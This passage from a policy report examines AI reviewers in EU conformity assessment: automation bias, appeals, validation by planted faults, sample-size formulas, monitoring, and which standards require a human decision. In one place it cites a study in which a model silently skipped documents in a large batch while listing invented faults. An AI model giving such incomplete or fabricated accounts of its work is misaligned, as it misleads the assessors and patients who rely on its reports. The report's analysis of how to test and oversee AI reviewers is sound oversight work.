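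The table compares four designs, using invented rates for the last column. In the first three, assessors are assumed to accept 30 per cent of the AI reviewer's wrong verdicts on the files they read. In the fourth, assessors working alone are assumed to miss 10 per cent of failing systems, independently of the AI reviewer, and a colleague is assumed to settle every disagreement correctly. The table leaves out any correct verdicts that assessors overturn.

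| What assessors do | Files read | False approvals left if assessors are perfect | False approvals left if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the flagged files | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| Read the flagged files and a random 10% of the rest | 370 | 18 | 18.6 |
| Read every file after seeing the AI's verdict | 1,000 | 0 | 6 |
| Judge every file before seeing the AI's verdict | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |

Assessors who judge first form an opinion before the AI reviewer can influence it. Judging first also makes it possible to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the standard method, which is to count how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

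In the West Point experiment, which used this order, participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These figures look much better than the radiologists', but the tasks differ too much to credit the order alone. The experiment also didn't cover errors of omission.

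People who have already committed to a judgment may also ignore good advice, as many participants did. An assessment body would therefore need a rule for disagreements between the human assessor and the AI, such as sending the file to a colleague who sees both opinions without knowing which is the AI's.

If assessors judge first, they still have to read everything, so the body saves hardly any time. It could reserve this design for the parts of a file where a mistake would be most harmful. For the pump, an assessor might judge the alarm tests and dosing limits unaided, but see the AI reviewer's findings first on labelling and record-keeping. Alternatively, the AI reviewer could collect the relevant passages but withhold its conclusion. The assessor would save time searching and still have to form an opinion, though they would probably not read a passage that the AI reviewer failed to collect.

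### What an appeal needs

Suppose a notified body refuses to certify the insulin pump because its AI reviewer found no evidence that the alarm works, and the assessor agreed. The manufacturer knows that the evidence is in an appendix. To get the mistake corrected, it first needs reasons specific enough to answer. If the refusal cites "no test of the low-battery alarm" rather than just "insufficient evidence of safety", the manufacturer knows which page to send.

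It also needs access to the evidence, including the passages the AI reviewer relied on and the instructions it followed. The notified body has to save these at the time, because running the model again later may not reproduce the grounds for the refusal. Suzuki's tests showed that the same model can cite different passages when a request is repeated.

Someone new has to hear the appeal, because the assessor who signed the refusal has a reason to defend it. But if that new person starts by running the same AI reviewer on the same file, they may well get the same wrong finding and take it as confirmation. They should read the disputed evidence before looking at any AI verdict.

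The appeal must also be decided by a deadline, since a small manufacturer may run out of money while it waits. Whoever hears the appeal must be able to reverse the refusal, not just recommend that the people who made it reconsider.

The AI Act guarantees little about appeals. Under Article 44(3), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body must give reasons when it suspends, withdraws or restricts a certificate because a system no longer meets the requirements. The same paragraph requires that "an appeal procedure against decisions of the notified bodies" be available, but it doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long they may take, who may bring one or who must set up the procedure. An older EU law on radio equipment, in its *Chapter IV Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, makes the member states responsible for setting it up.

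UKAS's June 2025 bulletin fills some of the gaps for the bodies it accredits. Someone not previously involved must make, or review and approve, the decision on a complaint about an AI system's output. The assessment body must gather the information needed to check the complaint, report on progress and formally notify the person who complained when the investigation ends. It may not discriminate against anyone for complaining. But the bulletin sets no time limit, and it explains existing accreditation requirements rather than adding new ones.

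The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules, but they cover decisions by online platforms. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their post or suspends their account. If the decision proves unfounded, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay". It must also give reasons for its answer and mention other ways to seek redress. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

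| | AI Act, Article 44(3) | UKAS bulletin, June 2025 | Digital Services Act, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Required when a body suspends, withdraws or restricts a certificate | Must report the result | Required |
| Access to the evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New reviewer | Not mentioned | Required | Qualified staff, not necessarily new |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | "Without undue delay" |
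| Power to reverse | Not spelled out | "Appropriate correction" | Duty to reverse |
| Who may use it | Not specified | Clients, and in principle affected third parties | Users, and people who reported content |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right belongs to individuals, so a company whose pump an AI reviewer rejects can't rely on it.

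A job applicant whom the CV tool rejects might be able to appeal the decision about that job, but not the assessment that let the tool onto the market. If a recruiter looked at the score before rejecting the applicant, the employer can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. The applicant could then lose a legal protection even if the recruiter follows the tool nearly every time and so provides no real check, which is close to what Green fears.

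### What reversal rates can tell us

There are no published statistics on appeals against AI-assisted conformity assessments. US health insurance offers an analogy. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which covers mostly older Americans, often require a doctor to get approval before they pay for a treatment. Some use AI to review the approval requests, but the published figures don't separate those cases from the rest.

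KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered.

The four-in-five reversal rate applies only to denials that were appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some of the reversed denials may not have been mistakes either, as KFF notes that some original requests may just have lacked the necessary documents. The reversals amount to about 380,000 cases, or 9 per cent of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if none were, to about 98 per cent,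 if all were. The high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate.

The reversal rate also depends on who decides. Kaiser reversed 51.0 per cent of appealed denials and Centene reversed 95.5 per cent. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires approval for far fewer services, the rate was 28.7 per cent in 2022.

The same distortion could arise in conformity assessment. In the 1,000-submission example, suppose an assessment body refuses all 300 flagged systems, 120 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do one in ten of the rightly refused, which makes 60 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. If the appeal reviewers decide every case correctly, they reverse 77 per cent of the refusals they review, although only 40 per cent of all refusals were wrong. The errors affecting the 60 wrongly refused applicants who don't appeal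 are never corrected.

Manufacturers would probably appeal more often than patients do, because they have lawyers and a product to sell. But they can also correct the file and resubmit it, and some will find that quicker than proving the first version was good enough. A body that receives few appeals therefore can't assume its refusals were right.

### Who complains about a false approval?

Appeals can't reduce the 20 false approvals in this example, because applicants don't appeal against certificates they wanted. But if the reviewers wrongly grant three of the 18 unjustified appeals, false approvals rise to 23.

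If the body uses appeal results to improve its AI reviewer, it also risks making the reviewer too lenient. Successful appeals show only where the reviewer was too strict, so a reviewer adjusted only on those cases would approve more and more systems. Complaints would fall, and the body could mistake this for improvement.

A false approval harms the child whose pump gives too much insulin and the woman the CV tool ranks too low. They aren't parties to the assessment and usually don't know it took place. Article 44(3) allows appeals against decisions "including on conformity certificates issued", which could be read as covering outsiders who object to a certificate, but it doesn't explicitly give them that right.

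The UKAS bulletin goes further in principle, stating that "impacted third parties" should be able to challenge AI-driven decisions that may harm them. Its clause on openness, however, calls for a complaints mechanism only for assessment bodies' clients. The complaints process must also cover internal challenges from whistleblowers. These may be more useful against false approvals, because an assessor can notice that the AI reviewer keeps accepting weak bias tests, which an outsider could not know.

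The Digital Services Act's complaints system is open both to people whose posts a platform removed and to people who reported a post that the platform left up. Under a similar system for conformity assessment, an outsider who reported a dangerous pump could challenge the notified body's decision to leave its certificate in place.

A rejected job applicant would find such a right hard to use alone. She knows she didn't get an interview, but discrimination by the CV tool shows up only when many applicants' scores are compared. A trade union, a patients' organisation or a university researcher could collect that evidence, as researchers did when they measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road. Rules on third-party complaints should therefore let organisations complain on behalf of others and allow outside test results as grounds for reopening a file.

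Manufacturers will object that competitors could use such complaints to delay rival products and discover trade secrets. Anyone can also use a language model to write a hundred plausible complaints in an afternoon. Both are reasons for the notified body to require some evidence before it reopens a case. The complainant doesn't need to see the confidential file. An assessor who wasn't involved in the first review can check the disputed point without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict, and the notified body can publish a short account of the result. The certificate could stay valid during this check unless there were signs of immediate danger.

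Some complaints will be about the assessment body rather than a single product. Article 37 of the AI Act (in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the European Commission ask a member state to suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements for its role. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. The Commission doesn't need a complaint from an applicant to do this, so it could act against a body that approves nearly everything and whose applicants have no reason to complain.

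The CV tool's provider carries out the assessment itself, so there is no notified body to complain to. But the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale. A union with evidence that the tool marks women down could complain to this authority, which would be the first outsider to look at the file that the provider's AI reviewer had passed.

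## How should an AI reviewer be tested and monitored?

An assessment body can find many of an AI reviewer's mistakes early by testing it on files whose faults are already known. Appeals and complaints reveal mistakes only after the reviewer has made them on real files. In its June 2025 bulletin, UKAS tells accredited bodies to show, by a documented procedure, that an AI system works before they use it in an assessment, to keep checking it afterwards and to take it out of service if it gives questionable results. The bulletin doesn't prescribe a test method or set numerical requirements. Validation should be "as extensive as necessary" for the application, so each body must decide what that means for its own files. In *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), UKAS promises case studies over the coming year.

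### Setting the limits first

An AI reviewer's task description should be specific enough to test, such as "Reads insulin-pump files of up to 400 documents in English or German and reports every requirement that lacks evidence" rather than "Reviews technical documentation". Staff can then also see that the body has not tested the reviewer on Polish files or pacemaker files.

The body then decides how often the reviewer may be wrong. For the pump, it might tolerate missing 1 per cent of safety-critical faults and 5 per cent of the others, and wrongly flagging 15 per cent of requirements that the file meets. These figures are invented, and the right ones depend partly on what happens after the AI's review. A body whose assessors read the alarm tests themselves, for example, can tolerate more missed faults there. The body should write the limits down before testing the reviewer, because once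 the results are in and the software is paid for, someone will be tempted to loosen the limits to fit the results.

### Planting faults

The body can test the reviewer on old files, but it knows only the faults that its assessors noticed in them. A reviewer that missed only the faults they missed would get a perfect score. Planting faults in a sound file avoids this problem because the tester knows what the reviewer should find. For example, the tester could delete the pump's alarm test or change a dose limit in one of two tables.

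The method is easy to get wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models found practically all of them, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting a sentence instead of inserting a mistake. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures, and no system flagged its absence. Much of an assessor's job is to look for missing evidence, so a test without omissions would leave out the faults that matter most in the CV tool's file, such as the lack of any mention of applicants over 55.

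Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error was a figure that differed in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. Grading errors this way shows how small a fault can be before a reviewer misses it. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. Zubeldia and colleagues also had the reviewers read a clean copy of every paper to measure false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer that flagged everything would score perfectly.

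Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), an AI review system caught more than 70 per cent of contradictions planted in a paper's main claims. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the error in 16 per cent of them, or 26 per cent if a similar criticism counted. Part of the gap arises because the system was designed for machine-learning papers and the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics. But *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between artificial errors and errors that publishers had corrected.

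A notified body can narrow this gap by starting from faults that occur in practice. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a study of financial documents, experts wrote down typical errors they had seen in real documents, and a model then produced variants of them. A notified body could do the same with the questions its assessors have sent to pump manufacturers. Those questions wouldn't cover faults the assessors missed, but the body could find some of these in product recalls and accident reports.

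### How many cases are enough?

If a reviewer misses a share *p* of a certain kind of fault, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent faults of that kind is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent and *n* at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A reviewer that misses 5 per cent or more would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20. If the body sees no misses in the 59 cases, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent.

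Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives the general formula for a test without failures, in a report on how many nuclear weapons to sample from a stockpile:

upper limit on the miss rate = 1 − γ^(1/n)

Here γ is the accepted risk of being wrong, 0.05 in this example. The upper limit is just under 5 per cent with 59 cases and just under 1 per cent with 299. Manufacturers use the same reasoning when they inspect incoming parts, as Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* explains.

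If the reviewer misses something, the body needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed for a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The body has to choose a row in advance. If it plans 59 cases, sees a miss and then adds 34 more, it gives the reviewer a second chance that the calculation doesn't account for. The smallest test also fails many good reviewers. A reviewer with a true miss rate of only 1 per cent would pass the 59-case test 55 per cent of the time, but would pass the 124-case test, which allows up to two misses, 87 per cent of the time.

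All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Fifty-nine copies of one pump file, each with the same deleted test, amount to little more than one case, and running one case five times doesn't make it five cases. Faults in the same file aren't fully independent either, because a model that can't follow a badly organised file may miss several of them. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error from whole papers.

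The numbers also apply only to the mixture of faults in the test. If six of the 59 cases concern human oversight and the reviewer catches all six, its miss rate on oversight could still be as high as 39 per cent. To support a 5 per cent limit on the miss rate for each of the AI Act's seven requirements, the body would need 59 cases per requirement, or 413 in total.

A larger test doesn't make up for unrepresentative cases. Suppose a reviewer catches every obvious fault but misses half of the subtle ones, and 30 per cent of the faults in real files are subtle. Its true miss rate is 15 per cent. If the body tests the reviewer on 299 obvious faults, it will find no misses and conclude that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. That conclusion is correct for obvious faults but not for the mix of faults in real files.

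### Testing under working conditions

The reviewer should be tested with the same model, instructions, software and file length that staff will use. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50 per cent of planted faults when it received one document at a time, but 2.8 per cent when it received a large batch. Its output didn't mention that it had failed to process everything, and it confidently listed faults that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", in the style of the more absurd planted ones. If a body validated its reviewer on single documents and then gave it all 400 pump documents at once, the reviewer could miss nearly all the faults without any warning in the output.

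Invented findings are fairly easy to catch if the reviewer has to quote its evidence, because a simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the file. This check doesn't help find problems the reviewer overlooked.

### Authorising the reviewer

UKAS expects a body to make someone responsible for deciding whether an AI system is fit for purpose and authorising its use. That person should see the test results and the limits before deciding, and preferably have no stake in the purchase. UKAS also expects the body to publish how it validated the system. An applicant could then ask how many planted faults the reviewer missed, though the bulletin doesn't require the body to publish this figure.

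Aviation has more developed guidance on when software needs this kind of approval. DO-330 covers how to qualify the tools that engineers use to produce and check aircraft software. Qualifying a tool means showing that it can be trusted for a particular job on a particular system. Under the basic rule in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, normally doesn't need qualification because engineers test the resulting program.

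The amount of work depends on the harm a tool could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, lists three cases:

| What the tool can do wrong | Qualification level | A comparable use of AI for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 to 4, depending on how critical the software is | An AI that repairs the dosing software |
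| Fail to detect an error, when engineers also use its result to justify skipping other work | 4 for the more critical software, otherwise 5 | An AI reviewer whose approval of the file lets the body skip a laboratory test |
| Fail to detect an error | 5 | An AI reviewer that only reads the file |

Level 1 is the strictest and has 76 objectives, while level 5 has 14. At level 5, the engineers don't need evidence of how the tool was built. They test it as a black box to see whether it does its job.

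The aviation rule carries over well to an AI reviewer. Under it, the need for testing depends on what people stop doing when they use the tool, rather than on whether a person signs at the end. A checking tool must be qualified unless someone independently verifies its output, which includes redoing the activity it replaced. If the tool searches 400 documents for missing evidence, someone has to search those 400 documents too. An assessor who reads only the AI reviewer's findings hasn't done this. Almost any use of an AI reviewer that saves reading time would therefore require qualification.

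The black-box approach works best for tools that behave the same way every time. A conventional program that finds a division by zero in a piece of code today will find it tomorrow. The approach also seems convenient for language models, since their suppliers disclose little about how they build them. But in Suzuki's experiments with blood glucose meters, most commercial language models sometimes changed their verdict when they received the same request again. A single pass on a test case is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a conventional program, and the body should repeat at least some cases to see how much the verdicts vary.

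A conventional tool also has a written specification of the errors it can find. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors by mathematical proof, explains that DO-330 requires a document setting out what the tool should do and where its coverage ends. Nobody can write an equally precise document for a language model, because the body can define the task but can only use samples to estimate where the model fails.

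### When the supplier changes the model

UKAS expects a body to assess the effect of any change to a validated AI system and to validate the system again if the change affects the original results. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives similar guidance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). If a qualified checking tool or its operating environment changes, the company should analyse the impact and then verify or qualify the tool again. This can be a burden even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* notes that each release that changes what the program can do may need to be qualified again, which is difficult for a tool under rapid development.

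After a language model is retrained, the safe course is to rerun the whole test. Retraining can alter the model's behaviour on any criterion, and the supplier may not say what it did, so analysing the change can't narrow the test much. With a conventional tool, engineers can often see which parts of the code changed and retest those.

The body may not even know about a change. Litvak found that several of the models in the experiment had undated names, which suppliers can keep using when they replace a model with a newer one. The two commercial review products gave no version number at all, so only the test date indicated which version had been tested. A body should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. The body can also run a few dozen known cases every morning to detect unannounced changes.

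Newer models aren't always better at a given task. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 of Litvak's planted errors with extended reasoning, and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. The gap is too small to rank the two, but it gives no reason to skip testing after an upgrade. A reviewer that learns continuously from the files it reads is even harder to validate, because whatever it learns makes it different from the version that was tested. UKAS and DAkkS suggest that such systems may need continuous validation during operation.

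Rerunning the test costs little. GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, so reviewing 300 pump files would cost $9,000 even if each cost a hundred times as much. Creating 300 realistic files and having experts check them costs far more, and the body can't reuse them indefinitely, because developers may adapt the reviewer to them. Litvak published all the planted errors and accepts that they can no longer serve as a test, but considers it simple to repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

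### Monitoring and withdrawal

The reviewer can also get worse without any change to the model, for instance if manufacturers begin to submit scanned tables that it reads badly. UKAS expects bodies to record monitoring results so they can detect trends, and to check more often where the AI matters more to the outcome.

The share of files that the reviewer flags is easy to track, but if it falls from 30 to 20 per cent, the files may have improved or the reviewer may have become more lenient. To help tell which, the body can have people re-review a random sample of passed files. It can also plant a known number of faults in the daily work and count how many the reviewer flags.

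Suppose the body slips 20 files with planted faults into the queue each month and suspends the reviewer if it misses three or more. A reviewer that misses 2 per cent of such faults would be suspended in less than one month in a hundred. If its miss rate rose to 20 per cent, the chance of suspension in the first month would be about 80 per cent. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, the chance would be only about one in three, so the problem could continue for several months. Planting more files would shorten the delay. If assessors don't know which files are planted, the exercise also measures how often they repeat the reviewer's mistakes, but someone must make sure that no planted file leads to a real certificate.

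When the reviewer exceeds its limits, UKAS expects the body to take it out of service until somebody has corrected it and shown that it works. The body should decide beforehand who can stop work, withhold reports and authorise a restart. Otherwise, the reviewer is likely to stay in use while managers discuss whether its misses were bad luck, particularly if work is waiting.

### Recalling certificates

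A fault in the reviewer also casts doubt on the certificates it helped to produce. UKAS expects accredited bodies to analyse the fault's effect on earlier outcomes and, where necessary, notify clients and recall the work.

Suppose a notified body discovers in November that an update in March made its AI reviewer ignore tables saved as images. To find the affected certificates, it needs to know which version reviewed which file. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), which is about software development, recommends recording the instructions, model version, settings and any tool permissions for each run. With such records, the body might only have to search the files for 100 pumps, rather than every file reviewed since it bought the software.

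Most of the 100 certificates may be sound, since the reviewer's mistake matters only if an ignored table revealed a problem. The body shouldn't withdraw them all at once and leave patients without pumps. It can rerun the corrected reviewer on all 100 files, but people also need to read some of the files, because the correction may not have worked.

By Darby's calculations, if assessors read 37 of the 100 files and find nothing wrong, they can be 90 per cent confident that no more than five of the 63 unread files are bad. That is good evidence that the reviewer's fault did limited damage, but five possible bad certificates are too many for a device that can kill a child. The body should therefore read all 100 safety sections. A sample may be enough for less dangerous products.

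If the provider of the CV tool finds that its AI reviewer ignored the bias results, it has to repeat its own assessment. The provider has issued no certificate to withdraw.

### The same files for every assessment body

Notified bodies can each validate their own AI reviewer and still apply different standards. An accreditation body or the European Commission could check for this by sending them all the same test files and comparing the results, much as testing laboratories measure identical samples to see whether their instruments agree. Nobody appears to have done this with AI reviewers at notified bodies.

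Research on peer review suggests that the differences between models could be large. Given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, they found 61.3, 53.3 and 37.3 per cent. The detailed instructions halved the gap between best and worst, so shared instructions might reduce the differences between bodies that use different models, but would not remove them.

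The comparison should cover the body's whole procedure, including its assessors, since an attentive assessor can make up for a weak model. It should also include files with no faults, or a body that refuses every application will rank first. The organiser should not rank bodies on small differences, and Litvak warns against reading anything into a gap of a few errors out of 100. The test files should arrive as ordinary applications wherever possible, because bodies that recognise them will assign their best people to them.

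### Who checks the checker?

A large test produces thousands of findings, and someone has to decide which match the planted faults. The three peer-review studies gave this job to other AI models. Litvak's AI assistant at first matched errors by overly simple methods, and Litvak spot-checked only some of the later results. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judging models from different companies, and all three agreed in 93.5 per cent of cases in the first round. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A person checked the judging on only one paper.

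Adding another AI to check the judge would only move the problem. A better way out is to measure the judge against human answers on a small set of cases and correct for its errors. Teo and colleagues' judge recognised 86.8 per cent of the cases in which the reviewer had really found the planted contradiction, and it almost never gave credit on papers without one. The correction is:

true share found = (share the judge credits − judge's false credit rate) ÷ (judge's recognition rate − judge's false credit rate)

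If this judge credited a reviewer with finding 60 per cent of the faults and its false credit rate were 0.1 per cent, the reviewer would actually have found about 69 per cent. The judge's rates are also uncertain, because they come from a small set of human answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that builds this uncertainty into the pass mark, so a body with few human answers needs a better result before it may approve the system.

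People therefore don't have to check every finding, but they still have to supply the answers for the small set and confirm that planted faults really break a requirement and that "clean" files are clean. If a language model does all of this, the test will contain the faults that such a model can generate, and a reviewer built on the same model will do well on it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* similarly argues that a check is no longer independent if a model writes or changes the criteria for judging its own result.

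For some criteria, a measurement can end the regress of checking one judgement against another. A technician can weigh the insulin that the pump delivers, and the result does not depend on what the assessors or the AI believed. Where such measurements exist, they should take priority over expert judgement as the known answer.

### When the experts disagree

No instrument can measure whether the CV tool's human oversight is effective. Experts may disagree on such questions as sharply as they did on one AIReg-Bench extract, and a body that treats the majority view as the right answer may penalise a reviewer for being right. If the body removes all disputed cases, only the easy ones remain, and the measured error rate will understate the reviewer's error rate on the files that most need judgement.

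Discussion can settle some disagreements between experts. One expert may point to a sentence that the others missed, which may lead them to change their scores. It would be sensible for experts to judge alone and write down their reasons before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the answer by speaking first. Other disagreements will remain because the experts interpret a word such as "effective" differently. More discussion won't produce a known answer in these cases, so the authority responsible for the requirement should decide what it means or admit that several answers are acceptable.

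Until then, a miss rate has no clear meaning for those cases. A body can still test whether the reviewer recognises that such a case is open and refers it to a human assessor with the evidence for both sides. Suppose 60 of 300 test cases stay disputed. The body would calculate error rates from the other 240 and count how many of the 60 the reviewer refers. A reviewer that confidently approves 50 of the 60 fails this part of the test, even if most of the experts would have approved them too.

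## Who may take the decision, and who answers for a wrong one?

An accredited assessment body may not let an AI reviewer decide whether a product passes, however well the reviewer does in tests. UKAS and DAkkS write in their March 2026 bulletin that final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system under current accreditation frameworks". This rule covers both the decision and the formal review before it, in which someone checks whether the assessors gathered enough evidence. An AI reviewer may still read the insulin pump's file, look for gaps and propose findings.

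### Where the ban comes from

UKAS and DAkkS say the ban follows from existing rules, and UKAS repeated in a cover note on 6 March that their bulletin creates no new requirements. The rules are in the standards that accreditation bodies use to check assessment bodies. If one of those standards makes a competent person responsible for the certification decision, an assessment body can't replace that person with an autonomous system, whatever the system's technical qualities. The body therefore couldn't get permission by proving that its AI reviewer makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

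ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires the body to assign at least one person to review all the evaluation results, and a person or committee that took no part in the evaluation to make the decision. The standard dates from 2012, when no program could read a technical file and reach a verdict, so these requirements were presumably meant to address conflicts of interest rather than AI. ISO could drop them in a later edition, or keep them and give reasons that apply to AI.

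The same rule may also limit the use of AI as an adviser. If someone has to review all the results, an assessor who reads only the AI reviewer's one-page summary has arguably not met that requirement, even if they sign the certificate.

The bulletin doesn't cover every notified body. It comes from two national accreditation bodies, and those in other countries may interpret the same standards differently. The AI Act also lets a body apply for designation without being accredited, if it can prove its competence in another way. For the insulin pump, EU medical-device law fills this gap by requiring the people with overall responsibility for final reviews and certification decisions to be the notified body's own employees, not outside experts or subcontractors.

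An accredited body that adopts AI must notify its accreditation body as soon as possible. The notification should describe the AI's role in the process, what the system does, what data its developers trained it on and what kind of model it is. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out an extra assessment. A notified body that rents a commercial model will struggle to describe the training data, because suppliers disclose little about it. The bulletin doesn't explain what happens if the notified body can't provide this information.

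### Three newer standards that mention AI

ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, such as welders, has the most detailed rules on AI. ISO (2026) published a new edition in March and lists additional requirements for AI among the main changes. In the draft that ISO circulated beforehand, a body that uses AI has to:

- manage and monitor the AI to make sure it gives the intended results
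- have subject experts validate its output
- make sure staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- show that its use is valid, reliable and fair
- tell candidates when they are dealing with an AI

The body also has to publish where and how far it uses AI.

The draft forbids a certification body from delegating or outsourcing its decisions. This alone might not rule out an AI, since a program on the body's own computers isn't another organisation. But the draft also requires the personnel who make the decisions to be competent, and the published edition defines personnel as individuals. Together, these rules mean a person has to decide. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) sums this up as "No AI-only decisions". That seems a fair reading, although the draft has no such sentence.

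Under the new edition, an AI may supervise a welder's exam. It could probably also mark the written part if experts validate the results, but a person would still have to decide whether the welder gets the certificate.

It is less clear how much that person has to do. ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, a webinar page from an American accreditation body, lists questions from certification bodies. They asked how to document human oversight, and whether experts must mark up every AI-drafted exam question or whether a note in the minutes is enough. They also asked whether commercial AI tools are forbidden altogether, since a certification body has no say in how the supplier trains them.

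This standard doesn't apply to the assessment of AI products, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) treats it as a model for the other standards in the series.

The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, treats AI as equipment. ISO published the new edition in March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to adapt, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, Australia's accreditation body, the standard now lists AI alongside computers, augmented reality and remote inspection. The inspection body must make sure that the technology is suitable, protect the data and keep the software working. Its procedures must identify the activities in which an inspector's judgement may rely on technology, and must cover inspection results that come from AI.

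None of the clauses that NATA summarises bans decisions by AI outright. The two closest rules require that authorised personnel approve each report and that each report be traceable to the inspectors who did the work. A manager who approved sixty AI-written reports in an afternoon would comply with the first rule, at least on paper, but might have trouble tracing the reports to inspectors, as the second requires.

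ISO lists ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to designing assessment schemes, as a final draft in the approval phase. *naSRPS EN ISO/IEC 17067:2023*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), dates the next stage of the guide's European adoption to 30 September 2026. The wording may have changed since the June 2025 version.

That version covers assessments performed entirely by automated tools. ISO/IEC reason that every such tool has someone who created it or is responsible for its use, and that these people or organisations "indirectly perform" the assessment. Their responsibility can come from regulations, the legal system where the tool is used or a contract. The guide contains only recommendations, so it neither permits fully automated assessment nor makes anyone liable for it.

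If certifiers took this idea seriously, the conflict of interest would be more serious when one supplier's model runs both the product and a fully automated AI reviewer. A supplier that counts as one of the tool's creators would be indirectly assessing a product it earns money from. But a typical AI reviewer combines one company's model with another company's software and the notified body's own instructions, and the draft doesn't make clear which of these three organizations count as the tool's creators.

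| Standard | Covers | Status | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products | In use since 2012 | A person or committee that took no part in the evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifying people | New edition, March 2026 | The body's own competent personnel |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | New edition, March 2026 | Authorised personnel approve the report |
| ISO/IEC 17067 | Designing assessment schemes | Final draft, not yet approved | Not specified |

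### Is an AI supplier a subcontractor?

Two articles of the AI Act govern who may do a notified body's work. One of them, Article 31 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*), requires the body to be a legal person established in an EU member state, with the organisation and resources its tasks require. The body must have enough permanently available staff who know about AI systems and data, and enough competence of its own to evaluate work that outsiders do for it. It also needs liability insurance unless its member state bears the liability.

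Article 31 doesn't require a named person to take the decision, so the AI Act has no explicit equivalent of the ban by UKAS and DAkkS. But the staffing rules make leaving the decision entirely to an AI hard to defend, because a body that lets an AI decide about face-recognition systems must still employ people who can judge whether it decided well.

*Article 33*, as published on activeMind.legal, requires a notified body that subcontracts specific tasks to make sure the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, and to inform its own designating authority. The notified body needs the provider's agreement and takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's work. It must also keep the documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontract ends.

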